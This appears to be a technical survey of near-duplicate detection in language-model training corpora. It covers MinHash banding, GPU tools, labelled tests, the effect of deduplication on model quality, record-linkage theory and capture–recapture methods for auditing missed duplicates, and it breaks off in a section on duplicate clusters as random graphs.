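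In theory, prefix filtering misses no pair, but it scored 0.82. Part of the gap may come from the reference, because the team's prefix filter compares actual shingle sets and rejects pairs whose signatures overstate their similarity. The test counts each rejection as a miss. The score may also be lower because the pages arrived in batches. The guarantee holds only if shingles are ranked in the same order for every document, and the ranking changes as new pages change the shingle counts.

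The graph searches did worst because of how they measure distance. FAISS normally counts differing bits, and two unrelated hashes agree on about half of their bits by chance, so signatures with no hash in common still score as about half alike. The team then made FAISS count matching hashes instead, as MinHash requires, and recall fell further. Most pages in a graph share few or no hashes with the page being searched for, so many neighbours have the same score, and the scores don't show which link leads closer. When the team searched for pages it had just added to the index, the search found them only 4% of the time.

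The team's own system, FOLD, breaks these ties. It uses each of the 112 hashes to set one bit in a 4,096-bit string, then compares the strings. Different hashes sometimes set the same bit, and these collisions make tied scores slightly unequal, which is enough to guide the search.

At 30 million documents, the team scored each method by the share of the IBM tool's duplicates it found, which leaves out any duplicates the IBM tool missed. FOLD found 94% to 97%, well ahead of the rest. Milvus found 47% on C4 and 75% on RealNews, a corpus of news articles. FAISS, counting matching hashes, found 82% on RealNews but only 10% on a corpus of single news sentences.

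FOLD's advantage is speed on a corpus that keeps growing. The IBM tool has to check each new batch against everything already kept, and on the news sentences it slowed from 7,823 documents per second to 139. FOLD processed 220 to 551 documents per second at 30 million documents, depending on the corpus.

### Faster hardware and disagreeing tools

Graphics processors (GPUs) make banding much faster. *SEDD* (Son, Kim and Lee, 2025) deduplicated 100 GB of RealNews in 135 seconds on four GPUs. NVIDIA's NeMo Curator took about 17 minutes on the same hardware, and a program using 64 CPU threads took almost six hours. With 32 GPUs, SEDD processed 1.2 trillion tokens in under three hours.

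To check accuracy, the team compared every pair of signatures among a million RealNews articles, at a threshold of 0.8. This gave a reference list of 289,229 near-duplicates. SEDD reported 283,264, of which 281,355 were on the list, for a recall of 97.3% and a precision of 99.3%. The slow processor-based program came closest to the reference, with 288,683. As in the test by Bore's team, the reference comes from comparing signatures, so these figures measure how closely SEDD reproduces MinHash's results, not how well MinHash finds duplicates. The sample also had unusually many duplicates because the team kept groups of similar articles together when drawing it.

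A full comparison of all 365 million documents in C4 was infeasible, so Son and colleagues compared the two GPU tools with each other. NeMo Curator flagged 25.3 million documents as near-duplicates and SEDD flagged 27.2 million. Both tools flagged 24.5 million of the same documents, about 2.7 million were flagged only by SEDD, and about 0.8 million only by NeMo Curator.

One reason for the difference is how the tools treat documents that share a band. NeMo Curator picks one document from each such group and compares the others with it. If it picks A from a group of A, B and C, it never compares B with C in that band. B and C can then both survive even if they are near-identical, unless the tool compares them in another band. SEDD compares every pair in the group, which takes more computation but suits a GPU.

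The tools' results differ much more when their definitions of a near-duplicate differ. Using the IBM tool, Bore's team found that 2.0% of a 30-million-document sample of C4 were near-duplicates. Lee and colleagues had flagged 3.0% of the whole corpus, and Son's team found 7.5%. For RealNews, Bore's team found 7.2% and Son's team found about 18%, even though Son's team used the stricter threshold of 0.8.

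Sampling explains some of this for C4, because a document counts as a duplicate only if its partner is in the sample too. SEDD flagged 5.5% of a 50-million-document sample and 7.5% of the whole corpus. The choice of shingles probably matters more. Bore's team used five-word shingles, while Son's team defines its hash over runs of characters, and a small edit changes far fewer short runs of characters than runs of words. The teams may also count differently, since a group of ten copies contains ten duplicates or nine, depending on whether the kept copy counts. So the share of a corpus that a tool flags is weak evidence of its recall compared with another tool's, unless both define duplicates the same way.

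### A labelled test on scientific papers

Khan and colleagues planted duplicates so that their reference set of duplicates would not depend on signatures. They collected scientific articles from mathematics, physics, medicine and other fields, copied 1,000 of them, and converted each PDF to text with one of five extraction tools, dividing the PDFs about evenly among the tools. They also deleted random tokens from 419 documents. Some conversions failed, leaving 24,956 documents, about 4% of them planted copies.

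The five tools extract somewhat different text from the same PDF because they treat columns, formulas, headers and unclear characters differently. If the team assigned the tools at random, about four in five copied PDFs went through a different tool from the original. Similar differences arise when a corpus contains the same paper from both a preprint server and a publisher.

The team tried similarity thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and got the best F1 score at 0.6, well below the usual 0.8. A rough calculation shows why a strict threshold fails on such data. If one copy of a long article lacks a random 2% of its words, the two copies have a similarity of about 0.84 with five-word shingles. If it lacks 5%, the similarity is about 0.66. A reader would hardly notice the difference between these cases, but a threshold of 0.8 would catch the first pair and miss the second.

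This result doesn't show that 0.6 is the best threshold in general. The team tested nothing between 0.6 and 0.8, so the best value could lie there. A low threshold also reduces precision only slightly on research papers, because papers on different subjects share few shingles. Web pages built from one template may share most of theirs, so a low threshold could wrongly match them. In a method that deletes a document whenever a band matches, the threshold only sets the number and length of the bands. Khan's setting for 0.8, nine bands of 13 hashes, finds only 40% of pairs with 0.8 similarity, so some of the gain at 0.6 may come from bands that are easier to match.

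The same test covered methods that look for repeated paragraphs or n-grams instead of comparing documents in pairs. CCNet, an early pipeline for cleaning web text, and the pipeline for Dolma, a training corpus, hash each paragraph and look for exact repeats. Khan's team adapted both methods to judge whole documents by the share of their paragraphs that occur elsewhere. The adapted methods did poorly and tended to mark too many documents as duplicates.

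Dolma also has an n-gram version, and the DataComp-LM corpus uses a similar method. Both methods store every n-gram in a Bloom filter and delete a document if a large enough share of its n-grams is already there. They came close to MinHash but never matched it, missing many duplicates at high thresholds and flagging many non-duplicates at low ones.

Part of the problem is that the filter pools the n-grams of all documents. A paper full of stock phrases can score high even if no other single paper resembles it, so low thresholds produce false positives. A true copy with many extraction errors scores low, because one wrong word changes every n-gram that contains it. The n-gram methods were also slow. DataComp-LM's took an hour on the 25,000 documents, and Khan's team estimated that a tenth of its 39-million-document collection would take 160 hours. The team compared its own Python versions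 of all the programs, so the original software might be faster.

### Duplicates left in cleaned corpora

Searching a pipeline's output can also show what it missed. Lee and colleagues had removed about 3% of C4 as near-duplicates, but Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, still found near-duplicates easily in what remained. Their examples are automatically generated placeholder pages for former high-school students, with the same wording except for the school and the person's name, which appears in six places. Zhang's team found that the edit distances between these pages were close to the cutoff Lee's team had chosen.

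Edit distance and shingles can rate the same pair of these pages very differently. Two of the pages have 88 and 86 words, and 15 word edits turn one into the other, so about 83% of the words match. But the names occur throughout the text, and each one changes six five-word shingles. The pages share only 41 of 125 distinct shingles, a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. With 14 bands of 8 hashes, such a pair becomes a candidate about 0.2% of the time, so it would almost never reach a later edit-distance check.

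Zhang and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to find which documents a model predicts well only if it has trained on them. The pattern was about the same for the original and the deduplicated C4, and the team suggests that removing 3% of the data was too little to change it.

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) assembled a Polish corpus of 298,102 documents printed between 1800 and 1918, mostly newspaper and magazine issues. He searched for near-duplicates using MinHash with five-word shingles, eight bands of eight hashes and a threshold of 0.8, and removed 418 documents, which made up 0.2% of the text. Most were repeated uploads of the same scan, or newspaper issues that libraries had catalogued under several numbers.

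Kocur then held out a random 1% of each source for testing, 2,944 documents in all. For each one he calculated its containment, the share of its five-word shingles that occur anywhere in the rest of the corpus. In the first round, 51 documents had a containment of 0.9 or more. They were copies of the same newspaper issues with a similarity of about 0.75, just below his threshold, and books that two libraries had scanned. After three rounds he had moved 180 documents, 6% of the sample, back to the training set because at least half of their shingles also occurred there.

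Because the sample was random, it can be used to estimate figures for the whole corpus. If 1.7% of all documents have a containment of 0.9 or more, there are about 5,000 of them, compared with the 418 that Kocur removed. Not all of them would need to be removed, since one of each set of copies should stay. The larger figure of 6% is weaker evidence of copying, because a newspaper issue can reach a containment of 0.5 just by sharing advertisements, mastheads and stock phrases with many other issues.

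Kocur points out that two editions of one work, one typed cleanly and one scanned in the old spelling, share too few shingles for his search to find. Even two scans of the same edition can have low similarity. In passages that Kocur corrected by hand, the scanning software had misread about 4.7% of words. If two scans of a page each had errors at that rate, scattered independently, their similarity would be only about 0.45. Errors in real scans tend to bunch together, which spoils fewer shingles, so the true similarity is probably higher. Still, a threshold of 0.8 mostly finds copies of a single scan rather than separate scans of the same page.

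Parts of documents are repeated much more often than whole documents. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deduplicated a whole corpus with MinHash, then split the remaining documents into lines and, separately, into sentences, and counted how often each piece occurred. The table gives the share of total text length made up of pieces with a given number of copies.

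| Copies in the corpus | Split into lines | Split into sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 42.9% |
| 2 to 4 | 21.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 to 20 | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| More than 20 | 11.1% | 16.7% |

Nearly half of the text when split into lines, and more than half when split into sentences, consisted of pieces that occurred more than once, even though the corpus had few near-duplicate documents left. These shares somewhat overstate exact repetition because Wang's team replaced numbers with a placeholder before comparing pieces, so two lines that differ only in a date or a price count as the same. A document search could still remove much less than this, because each repeated piece sits inside a document that may be otherwise unique.

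Combining corpora also creates duplicates. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a paper on a family of small language models, combined several existing collections and deduplicated across them. It removed exact copies, then documents whose embeddings (vectors that a neural network computes for their content) had a cosine similarity above 0.92. This removed 11.6% of the tokens, most of them in overlaps between collections derived from Common Crawl, which can't be found by deduplicating each collection separately.

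Reflection AI acknowledges both search misses and definition misses in deduplicating its later training tasks, and calls the process a "practical but imperfect control" on repetition and contamination.

### Useful text that pipelines delete

A looser search finds more copies but also deletes documents that are not redundant. Son's team illustrates duplicates in RealNews with two articles that open with the same paragraph on why profit margins matter. One then discusses a medical device company and the other a maker of household goods. Deleting one removes the repeated template from the training data, but also removes whatever that article reported about its company.

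Grouping makes such losses larger. Many pipelines, including SEDD, link every pair of duplicates, treat each set of linked documents as one group, and keep a single member. If A matches B and B matches C, the program deletes two of the three, even if A and C are not near-duplicates. Jaccard distance (1 − J) obeys the triangle inequality, and with a threshold of 0.8, each link covers a distance of at most 0.2. Documents two links apart therefore have a similarity of at least 0.6, and documents three links apart at least 0.4, but documents five links apart may have nothing in common. Long chains are most likely among pages built from one template, where each page differs a little from the next. FOLD avoids the problem by deleting a new document only if it resembles one already kept.

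Reflection AI accepts some of these errors in exchange for speed. It designed the pipeline for its main training text to favour recall. For very repetitive groups and very long documents, the pipeline sometimes deletes the lower-ranked documents without checking the edit distance. The near-duplicate stage deleted more than half of the web text left after exact duplicates were removed, as the following figures for English-language data show.

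| Web text | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.9 trillion tokens | 0.6 trillion | 36% |
| Code | 2.4 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 52% |
| Science and engineering | 6.9 trillion | 4.0 trillion | 42% |
| Other English text | 100.8 trillion | 47.0 trillion | 53% |
| Total | 111.0 trillion | 52.7 trillion | 53% |

Removal on this scale is plausible for raw web data, since Bore's team flagged 41% of the documents in its Common Crawl sample. But if just 1% of the deleted text was unique, the company lost about 580 billion unique tokens. Quality filters later discarded about four fifths of the remaining text, so they would probably have removed most of those tokens anyway.

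The company then deliberately repeated text, training on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones. This averaged 1.7 passes, with 2.3 for code and more repeats for English text that its classifiers had rated highly. These repeat counts are far below the roughly 100 at which Chudnovsky and colleagues measured the greatest damage. Deduplication let the company choose what to repeat, whereas in raw web data advertisements and templates would have repeated most.

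### Deduplication strength and model quality

Whether a pipeline deletes too much depends on how well a model trained on its output performs. Most published experiments compare some deduplication with none and usually find a modest gain. Son and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on three versions of the same data and tested it on four standard benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge.

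| Benchmark | Score without deduplication | Change with NeMo Curator | Change with SEDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 43.8 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| MMLU | 37.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 60.5 | +1.4 | +0.9 |
| WinoGrande | 54.6 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Differences of less than two points could partly be chance, and the two tools are too close to rank. The clearer benefit is that training on the SEDD version matched training on the raw data with 10% fewer tokens, which saves about a tenth of the compute.

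*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus, reports a larger experiment. For each of several test languages, the team trained one model on 350 billion tokens from before deduplication and one on 350 billion from after it. They deduplicated each language's entire dataset using MinHash with 14 bands of 8 hashes. Models usually did better after deduplication, but the size of the effect varied greatly between languages and had no visible relation to how much text a language has. A setting that suits English may therefore be too strict or too loose for other languages. The team also recorded how many copies of each surviving document there had been, so that they could later test giving documents with many copies more weight in training.

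Methods that compare meaning instead of wording have had mixed results. In the experiments for *CuraWeb* (2026), another web corpus, leaving out semantic deduplication made models worse throughout training, which its makers attribute to pages built from templates. But removing still more text did not help *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a small language model for manufacturing texts. Its developers applied D4, a more aggressive method that also groups texts by embedding, to data they had already deduplicated, and the resulting model was no better at recognizing technical terms. The comparison ran for only 12,500 training steps and used a single benchmark, so they could have missed a small effect.

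There is also evidence that removing more repetition can make a model worse. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of FineWeb, a large English web corpus, tested several versions of a rule that kept only one copy of each repeated line across the whole corpus. All of them produced worse models than FineWeb's standard method, which applies MinHash to each of Common Crawl's periodic snapshots separately and so leaves copies of a page that appear in different snapshots. Because the rule compared lines instead of documents and covered the whole corpus instead of one snapshot, the result doesn't isolate the harm from searching more widely.

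Wang's team read samples of the repeated pieces and offers an explanation. Pieces with many copies were mostly navigation menus, copyright notices, advertisements and automatic messages. Pieces with only a few copies were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations, and text shared between versions of a document. Long repeated pieces were more often templates or wholesale copying, while short ones included titles and common phrases that different writers had used independently. A rule that keeps only one copy of each piece treats a menu on 10,000 pages the same as a quotation on three, and leaves gaps in documents that quoted the passage.

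The team's own method counts the copies of each piece across the whole corpus and sets a different limit for each. It keeps most copies of rare or short pieces and deletes a much larger share of common or long ones. It also evaluates neighbouring deletions together, to avoid leaving documents in fragments. On the educational subset of FineWeb, models trained on the result scored higher overall than models trained with the other methods the team compared, and on a web corpus containing code they improved on every benchmark. This supports keeping some duplicates deliberately, but the experiment tested the whole method, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra copies.

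## Estimating missed duplicates with record linkage theory

Record linkage is the task of finding records that refer to the same person, business or other entity when they share no reliable identifier. Statisticians worked on it for decades before anyone deduplicated web text. They faced the same problem of having too many pairs to compare, so they developed ways to estimate how many matches they had missed.

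*(Almost) all of entity resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) traces the term "record linkage" to a 1946 paper by H. Dunn. In 1959, Newcombe and colleagues built the first automated system, which matched birth records to the parents' marriage records. It compared two records only if the surnames had the same Soundex code, a code that similar-sounding names usually share. It then calculated how much more likely the observed agreements were for a true match than for an unrelated pair. The system found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

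### The Fellegi–Sunter model

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned this approach into a formal theory in 1969. Their model compares two records field by field and writes the result as a pattern γ, such as "surname agrees, birth year agrees, town differs". It uses two probabilities for each pattern: m(γ), the chance of seeing it in a true match, and u(γ), the chance of seeing it in a non-match. The weight of the pattern is

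W(γ) = log( m(γ) / u(γ) )

If errors in one field are independent of errors in the others, m and u are products over the fields, and the weight is the sum of one term per field.

*Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (Sadinle, 2016) sets out the decision rule. The designer chooses the share of non-matches that the rule may wrongly link and the share of matches that it may wrongly reject. The rule links the patterns with the highest weights until their u values add up to the first share, and rejects those with the lowest weights until their m values add up to the second. People then examine the remaining pairs, a step called clerical review. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same two error rates sends fewer pairs to review. Linking the patterns with the highest ratios of m to u first finds the most true matches for a given share of false links.

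Suppose two lists give each person's surname, birth year and town. These fields agree in 95%, 90% and 80% of true matches, and in 1%, 2% and 10% of unrelated pairs. The table uses base-2 logarithms, and the rule may link 0.02% of non-matches and reject 1.4% of matches.

| Surname | Birth year | Town | m | u | Weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | agrees | 0.684 | 0.00002 | 15.1 | link |
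| agrees | agrees | differs | 0.171 | 0.00018 | 9.9 | link |
| agrees | differs | agrees | 0.076 | 0.00098 | 6.3 | review |
| differs | agrees | agrees | 0.036 | 0.00198 | 4.2 | review |
| agrees | differs | differs | 0.019 | 0.00882 | 1.1 | review |
| differs | agrees | differs | 0.009 | 0.01782 | −1.0 | reject |
| differs | differs | agrees | 0.004 | 0.09702 | −4.6 | reject |
| differs | differs | differs | 0.001 | 0.87318 | −9.8 | reject |

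Even these low error rates produce many false links, because non-matches vastly outnumber matches. If both lists cover the same 10,000 people, there are 100 million pairs and only 10,000 matches. The rule links 8,550 of the matches along with about 20,000 non-matches, and sends about 1.2 million pairs to reviewers. Linking only pairs that agree on all three fields gives 6,840 true links and about 2,000 false ones. Matches are far rarer among pairs of documents in a web corpus, so a text pipeline needs much stronger evidence before it treats two documents as copies.

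Weights can also depend on the value that two records share. In Binette and Steorts's example, two records with the first name Xander are more likely to match than two with the first name John. Similarly, a shared rare shingle is better evidence of copying than a shared stock phrase, but Jaccard similarity counts both equally.

Designers rarely have labelled pairs to measure m and u from, so they usually treat the observed patterns as a mixture of two groups and estimate m, u and the share of matches together. Sadinle warns that this procedure finds two groups even if the files have nobody in common. He cites conditions that William Winkler drew from experience at the US Census Bureau. Matches should make up more than 5% of the pairs and be well separated from non-matches, typing errors should be rare, and some fields should be redundant to make up for errors in others.

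A collection of a billion documents can't meet the 5% condition unless a first stage removes nearly all the unrelated pairs. The model can fail badly when its assumptions are wrong. In *CVPL*, Khvatov and Neyman (2026) tested the model on 10,000 simulated marketing records that they had altered to protect privacy. It linked 93% of the records, but only 13% of its links were correct.

### Misses from blocking

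Blocking restricts the comparison to pairs that share a key, such as a postal code. Banding is a form of blocking in which each band of the signature is a key. If a true match shares no key, the matching model never evaluates it, so

total recall = blocking recall × matching recall among pairs that share a block

If blocking keeps 90% of the true matches and the matching model accepts 95% of those, total recall is 85.5%. A team that tests the model only on pairs within blocks will measure 95% recall, however many matches blocking lost.

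Steorts, Ventura and colleagues measured these losses in *A Comparison of Blocking Methods for Record Linkage* (2014), using simulated data for which they knew every match. One file had 10,000 records with names and dates of birth, including 1,000 duplicates with one error each. For several blocking rules, the table gives the recall, the reduction ratio (the share of all pairs that the rule discards), and the approximate number of pairs left from the original 50 million.

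| Rule for keeping a pair | Recall | Reduction ratio | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last names both agree | 39.2% | 99.98% | 10,000 |
| Day, month and year of birth all agree | 59.3% | 99.99% | 5,000 |
| Year of birth agrees | 84.2% | 98.75% | 625,000 |
| Decade of birth agrees | 93.2% | 87.76% | 6.1 million |
| First or last name agrees | 99.2% | 97.36% | 1.3 million |
| Day, month or year of birth agrees | 100% | 87.61% | 6.2 million |
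| At most three of the five fields differ | 100% | 99.26% | 370,000 |
| Same, and both names are within three letter edits | 100% | 99.97% | 15,000 |

Requiring both names to agree misses most duplicates, while accepting a match on either name misses almost none. Banding combines the two kinds of rule, since every hash in a band must agree but a match in any one band is enough. The last rules in the table perform best, but they need a quick check of every pair, which is practical for 10,000 records but not for a billion documents.

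The results depended heavily on how many errors the duplicates had. In another file, where each duplicate had five errors spread over eight fields, the rule requiring both names to agree found only 1.3% of the matches. Keeping every pair that agreed on at least one field found 93% of the matches but discarded only 41% of the pairs. With the limit on letter edits added, this rule discarded 99.92% of the pairs and still found 92.8% of the matches.

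Steorts and colleagues also tried MinHash with banding, treating each record as a string of characters. They then split large groups of linked records into smaller blocks, which can itself separate true matches. With about 21 bands, this method found about 96% of the duplicates in the first file, but recall fell below 40% with shingles of four characters or fewer. In the file with more errors, the best setting found close to 90%. They could choose these settings only because they had labels for every match.

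### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete searches. Biologists use it to count animals by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one search finds 900 duplicate pairs, a second finds 800, and 720 pairs are in both lists. The second search found 720 of the 900 pairs in the first list, or 80%. If the searches are independent, it also found 80% of all the pairs, so its 800 pairs imply a total of 1,000. In general, the estimate is

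N = n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> / n<sub>12</sub>

where n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the sizes of the two lists and n<sub>12</sub> is their overlap. The two searches together found 900 + 800 − 720 = 980 different pairs, which leaves an estimated 20 that both missed.

The estimate is too low if pairs that are easy for one search to find are also easy for the other. Suppose the lists have 760 pairs in common instead of 720. The formula then gives a total of 947. The searches together found 940 pairs, so the estimated number missed by both is seven. If the true total is still 1,000, both missed 60. The standard error of the original estimate is about five pairs, so dependence can cause a much larger error than chance does. A larger sample won't remove the error from dependence.

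Dependence in the other direction makes the estimate too high. In the first file that Steorts and colleagues tested, matching on day of birth finds 861 of the 1,000 duplicates and matching on month finds 884. Because each duplicate has only one error, very few differ in both. The recall figures for the birth-date rules imply that 745 to 751 duplicates agree on both, so the estimated total is between 1,013 and 1,022.

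Researchers have long proposed using this method to measure what blocking misses, with two blocking keys as the two searches. Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage*, argue that it is rarely practical, because independent keys usually don't exist and identifying every true match that each key finds takes too much work in files with millions of records.

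*Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) lists the standard assumptions of capture-recapture estimation. The population must not change between the searches, the searches must be independent, at least one of them must be equally likely to find every item, the lists must contain no duplicates or items that don't belong, and the matching between the lists must be perfect. Perfect matching is easy for pairs of documents, because a program can match the two lists by document number. False positives are items that don't belong, so each list needs checking first. The hardest condition to meet for text is that at least one search be equally likely to find every pair, since MinHash finds very similar pairs much more often than pairs near the threshold.

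### Estimating errors without reviewers

Researchers at Statistics Canada have developed a method that counts each record's neighbours, meaning the records in the other file that the blocking or linkage rule pairs with it. The method needs neither independent keys nor clerical review. Suppose the other file is a complete register with one entry per person. Each record then has exactly one true match, which the rule finds with probability p, and a number of false neighbours that follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ.

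In the simplest case, p and λ are the same for all records. The average number of neighbours is p + λ, and the variance is p(1 − p) + λ. Subtracting the variance from the average leaves p², so

p = √(average − variance)

Estimating the rule's recall and precision doesn't require reviewing any pairs by hand. If records have 1.4 neighbours on average, with a variance of 0.59, then p is √(1.4 − 0.59), or 0.9, so recall is 90%. Each record has 0.5 false neighbours on average, so precision is 0.9/1.4, or 64%.

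This simple version fails when some records have many more false neighbours than others, as those of people with common names do. The extra variance makes the formula underestimate recall, and the formula has no solution if the variance exceeds the average. The Statistics Canada model therefore divides the records into several classes, each with its own p and λ, and estimates these values from the full distribution of neighbour counts. It does not assume that errors in different fields are independent. *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage* (Dasylva and Goussanou, 2022) uses this approach to estimate how many matches blocking loses.

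If the register is incomplete, a record may have no true neighbour either because the rule missed the match or because the person isn't in the register. The 2024 paper shows that the neighbour counts can then be used to estimate only the product of the register's coverage and the rule's recall. To separate them, one needs to know one of the two, or to compare several linkage rules and make assumptions about how agreements on different fields are correlated in true matches.

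Text deduplication breaks the model's main assumption more seriously, because a web page may have thousands of true neighbours, while the model allows only zero or one. The method would fit a narrower task, such as matching articles from one archive to a second archive that holds exactly one copy of each.

### When records carry too little information

No method can link records reliably if they contain too little information. Johndrow, Lum and Dunson studied this problem in *Theoretical Limits of Record Linkage and Microclustering* (2017) because human rights groups need to combine lists of people killed in conflicts such as the Syrian civil war. Survivors often supply the names, dates and places from memory, and many victims share names.

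The paper first considers error-free records that contain only a name. If five people share a name, the best a program can do is match their five records in one list to the five in the other at random. Each match has a one-in-five chance of being right, so on average one is correct. The same holds for a group of any size, so the expected number of correct matches is the number of distinct names. Using census name frequencies, and assuming that first and last names are independent, the paper calculates that matching the US population by name alone would identify about 28% of people correctly. The chance of exceeding 29% is below 10<sup>−51</sup>.

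Noise adds a further limit. Suppose N people have true values spaced evenly along a line of length ℓ, and each record shows the person's value plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Even a program that knows all the true values assigns a record correctly with probability of only about

2Φ( ℓ / (2Nσ) ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the noise is a quarter of the gap between neighbouring people, the program is right about 95% of the time. Doubling the population halves the gap and lowers accuracy to 68%, and doubling it again lowers accuracy to 38%. To keep accuracy constant, measurements have to become more precise in proportion to the population. Johndrow and colleagues show that adding fields as the population grows greatly reduces the precision required.

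Steorts, Barnes and Neiswanger (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Graphical Record Linkage*, prove a limit for records made up of categories or strings, such as names. The chance of linking a record to the wrong entity is at least

1 − (γ + ln 2) / ln(N − 1)

where N is the number of possible entities. In this formula γ is not an agreement pattern but an upper bound on how different the records of two entities can look, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. More fields raise γ, and more errors lower it. If γ is 5, the error rate is at least 18% for a thousand entities, 59% for a million and 73% for a billion. The authors found the bound loose for records made up only of categories, so real errors there can be much higher. They take some encouragement from how slowly it rises with the number of records.

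These limits concern whether two records have the same origin. Near-duplicate detection tests whether two texts are similar, which a program with enough compute can always determine exactly. The limits matter when the aim is to find copies that no longer look alike. A long article contains hundreds of distinct shingles, so it usually retains enough information to identify its source even after heavy editing. A short exam question or photo caption may not, because two people could have written the same words independently.

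Johndrow and colleagues also found that one can sometimes estimate a total accurately without knowing which records match. They simulated several lists that together left out about a quarter of a population, then linked the lists with increasing amounts of noise. The share of records linked correctly fell sharply, but the estimate of how many people were missing from every list stayed about as accurate. This suggests that an auditor could estimate how many copies survived deduplication without finding them all. However, the simulated lists were independent by design, so the problem of dependence remains.

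### Auditing a deduplication run

An audit should estimate search misses and definition misses separately. An obvious way to estimate search misses is to run MinHash again with different random hash functions and apply capture–recapture to the two lists of detected pairs. The two runs are independent for any given pair, but both are less likely to find pairs near the threshold than very similar ones, so this method underestimates the number of search misses.

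Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 near-duplicate pairs, half with a similarity of 0.95 and half with 0.80, and the pipeline uses nine bands of 13 hashes. By the banding formula, each run finds nearly all of the first half and 40% of the second, or about 700 pairs. Two runs have about 580 pairs in common, so the estimated total is 700 × 700 / 580, or about 845, which is below the true 1,000. Estimating the total separately for each level of similarity corrects this. At 0.80, each run finds 200 pairs, with 80 in common, so the estimate is 200 × 200 / 80, or 500, which is correct.

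One run can be enough, because the banding formula gives the probability P(s) of finding a pair with similarity s. Each pair found can be counted as 1/P(s) pairs. The 200 pairs found at similarity 0.80 each count as 2.5, which again gives 500. This requires the exact Jaccard similarity of each pair, because the signatures of pairs that match on a whole band tend to overstate their similarity. The estimate also becomes unreliable where P(s) is very small, because a few chance finds then count as a great many pairs.

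An auditor can avoid relying on the formula by drawing 1,000 documents at random from the deduplicated corpus and comparing each with every other document. For a billion documents, that is 10<sup>12</sup> comparisons, which would take about 28 hours at the speed of the five-day comparison by Bore's team. Signatures are accurate enough for the first pass if the cutoff is well below the threshold, such as 0.7 for a threshold of 0.8, and the program then calculates the exact similarity of the pairs that pass.

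Suppose 30 of the 1,000 documents still have a near-duplicate. That is 3%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point, so about 30 million documents in the corpus still have one. If most of them are in pairs, about 15 million redundant copies remain. If the pipeline removed 100 million, it caught about 87% of all the redundant copies. Kocur checked his Polish corpus in a similar way, but used containment instead of Jaccard similarity.

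Neither the reruns nor the sample can estimate definition misses, because both use the pipeline's own definition of a duplicate. Finding paraphrases or copied clauses takes a different detector, such as a suffix array for shared passages or an embedding search for similar meaning. These detectors also return many pairs that are not duplicates by any useful definition, so people have to label a sample of those pairs.

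Labelling randomly chosen pairs would be impractical, because in a billion-document corpus with 100 million missed pairs, only about one pair in five billion would be a missed duplicate. A paper in the *Proceedings of Statistics Canada Symposium 2016* explains that a sample for estimating recall has to come from all the pairs that no stage of the linkage matched, and suggests grouping those pairs by characteristics that affect the chance of a true match. For text, the pairs can be grouped by their score from the second detector. If an embedding search returns 50,000 pairs that the pipeline left in place, and reviewers judge 120 of a random 400 to be duplicates, then about 15,000 of the 50,000 are duplicates, with a margin of error of about 2,200.

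This figure still leaves out duplicates that both detectors missed. Capture–recapture can estimate those, but the result will probably be too low because both detectors tend to catch lightly edited copies and miss loose paraphrases. Reviewers also need a written definition of a duplicate. Binette and Steorts note that even experts can make mistakes and have biases when they label records.

The full comparisons by Bore's and Son's teams, Khan's planted copies and Kocur's sample each cover only part of such an audit. It is unclear whether any developer of a large training corpus has published an estimate, from capture–recapture or hand-labelled samples, that covers both.

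## From missed pairs to surviving copies

After a pipeline finds near-duplicate pairs, it decides which documents to delete. A missed pair doesn't always leave a surviving copy, because the pipeline may still connect the two documents through a third.

### Joining pairs into clusters

Most pipelines link every pair they flag and keep one document from each group of linked documents. These groups are the connected components of the graph formed by the links. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* finds them with union-find, which starts with every document in its own group, then goes through the flagged pairs once and merges the two documents' groups if they differ.

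Pipelines differ in which document they keep. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* keeps the first one processed, while Kocur kept the longest. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes keeping the most recently crawled version. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a corpus of European Portuguese, also records the size of each cluster, so that developers can repeat widely copied documents in training.

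Suppose A, B and C are copies of one article, and the search finds the pairs A and B and B and C but misses A and C. All three documents still end up in one component, and only one survives.

### Copies as a random graph

Suppose a corpus holds k copies of a text, and the search finds each pair of copies with probability p, independently of the other pairs. The pairs it finds are the edges of a random graph on the k copies, and the number of copies left after deduplication is the number of connected components in that graph.

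A lone pair leaves 2 − p documents on average. At p = 0.92, the rate at which 14 bands of 8 hashes propose pairs with a similarity of 0.8, that is 1.08. In a larger cluster, an extra copy usually survives only if the search misses all k − 1 of its pairs, so the average number of extra copies is roughly

k(1 − p)<sup>k−1</sup>

With ten copies and p = 0.5, the search misses half of the pairs but leaves about 10/512, or 0.02, extra documents on average. The table gives the exact averages. Its last column uses the rate at which nine bands of 13 hashes propose pairs with a similarity of 0.8.

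| Copies in the cluster | Extra copies at p = 0.92 | At p = 0.50 | At p = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 10 | under 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

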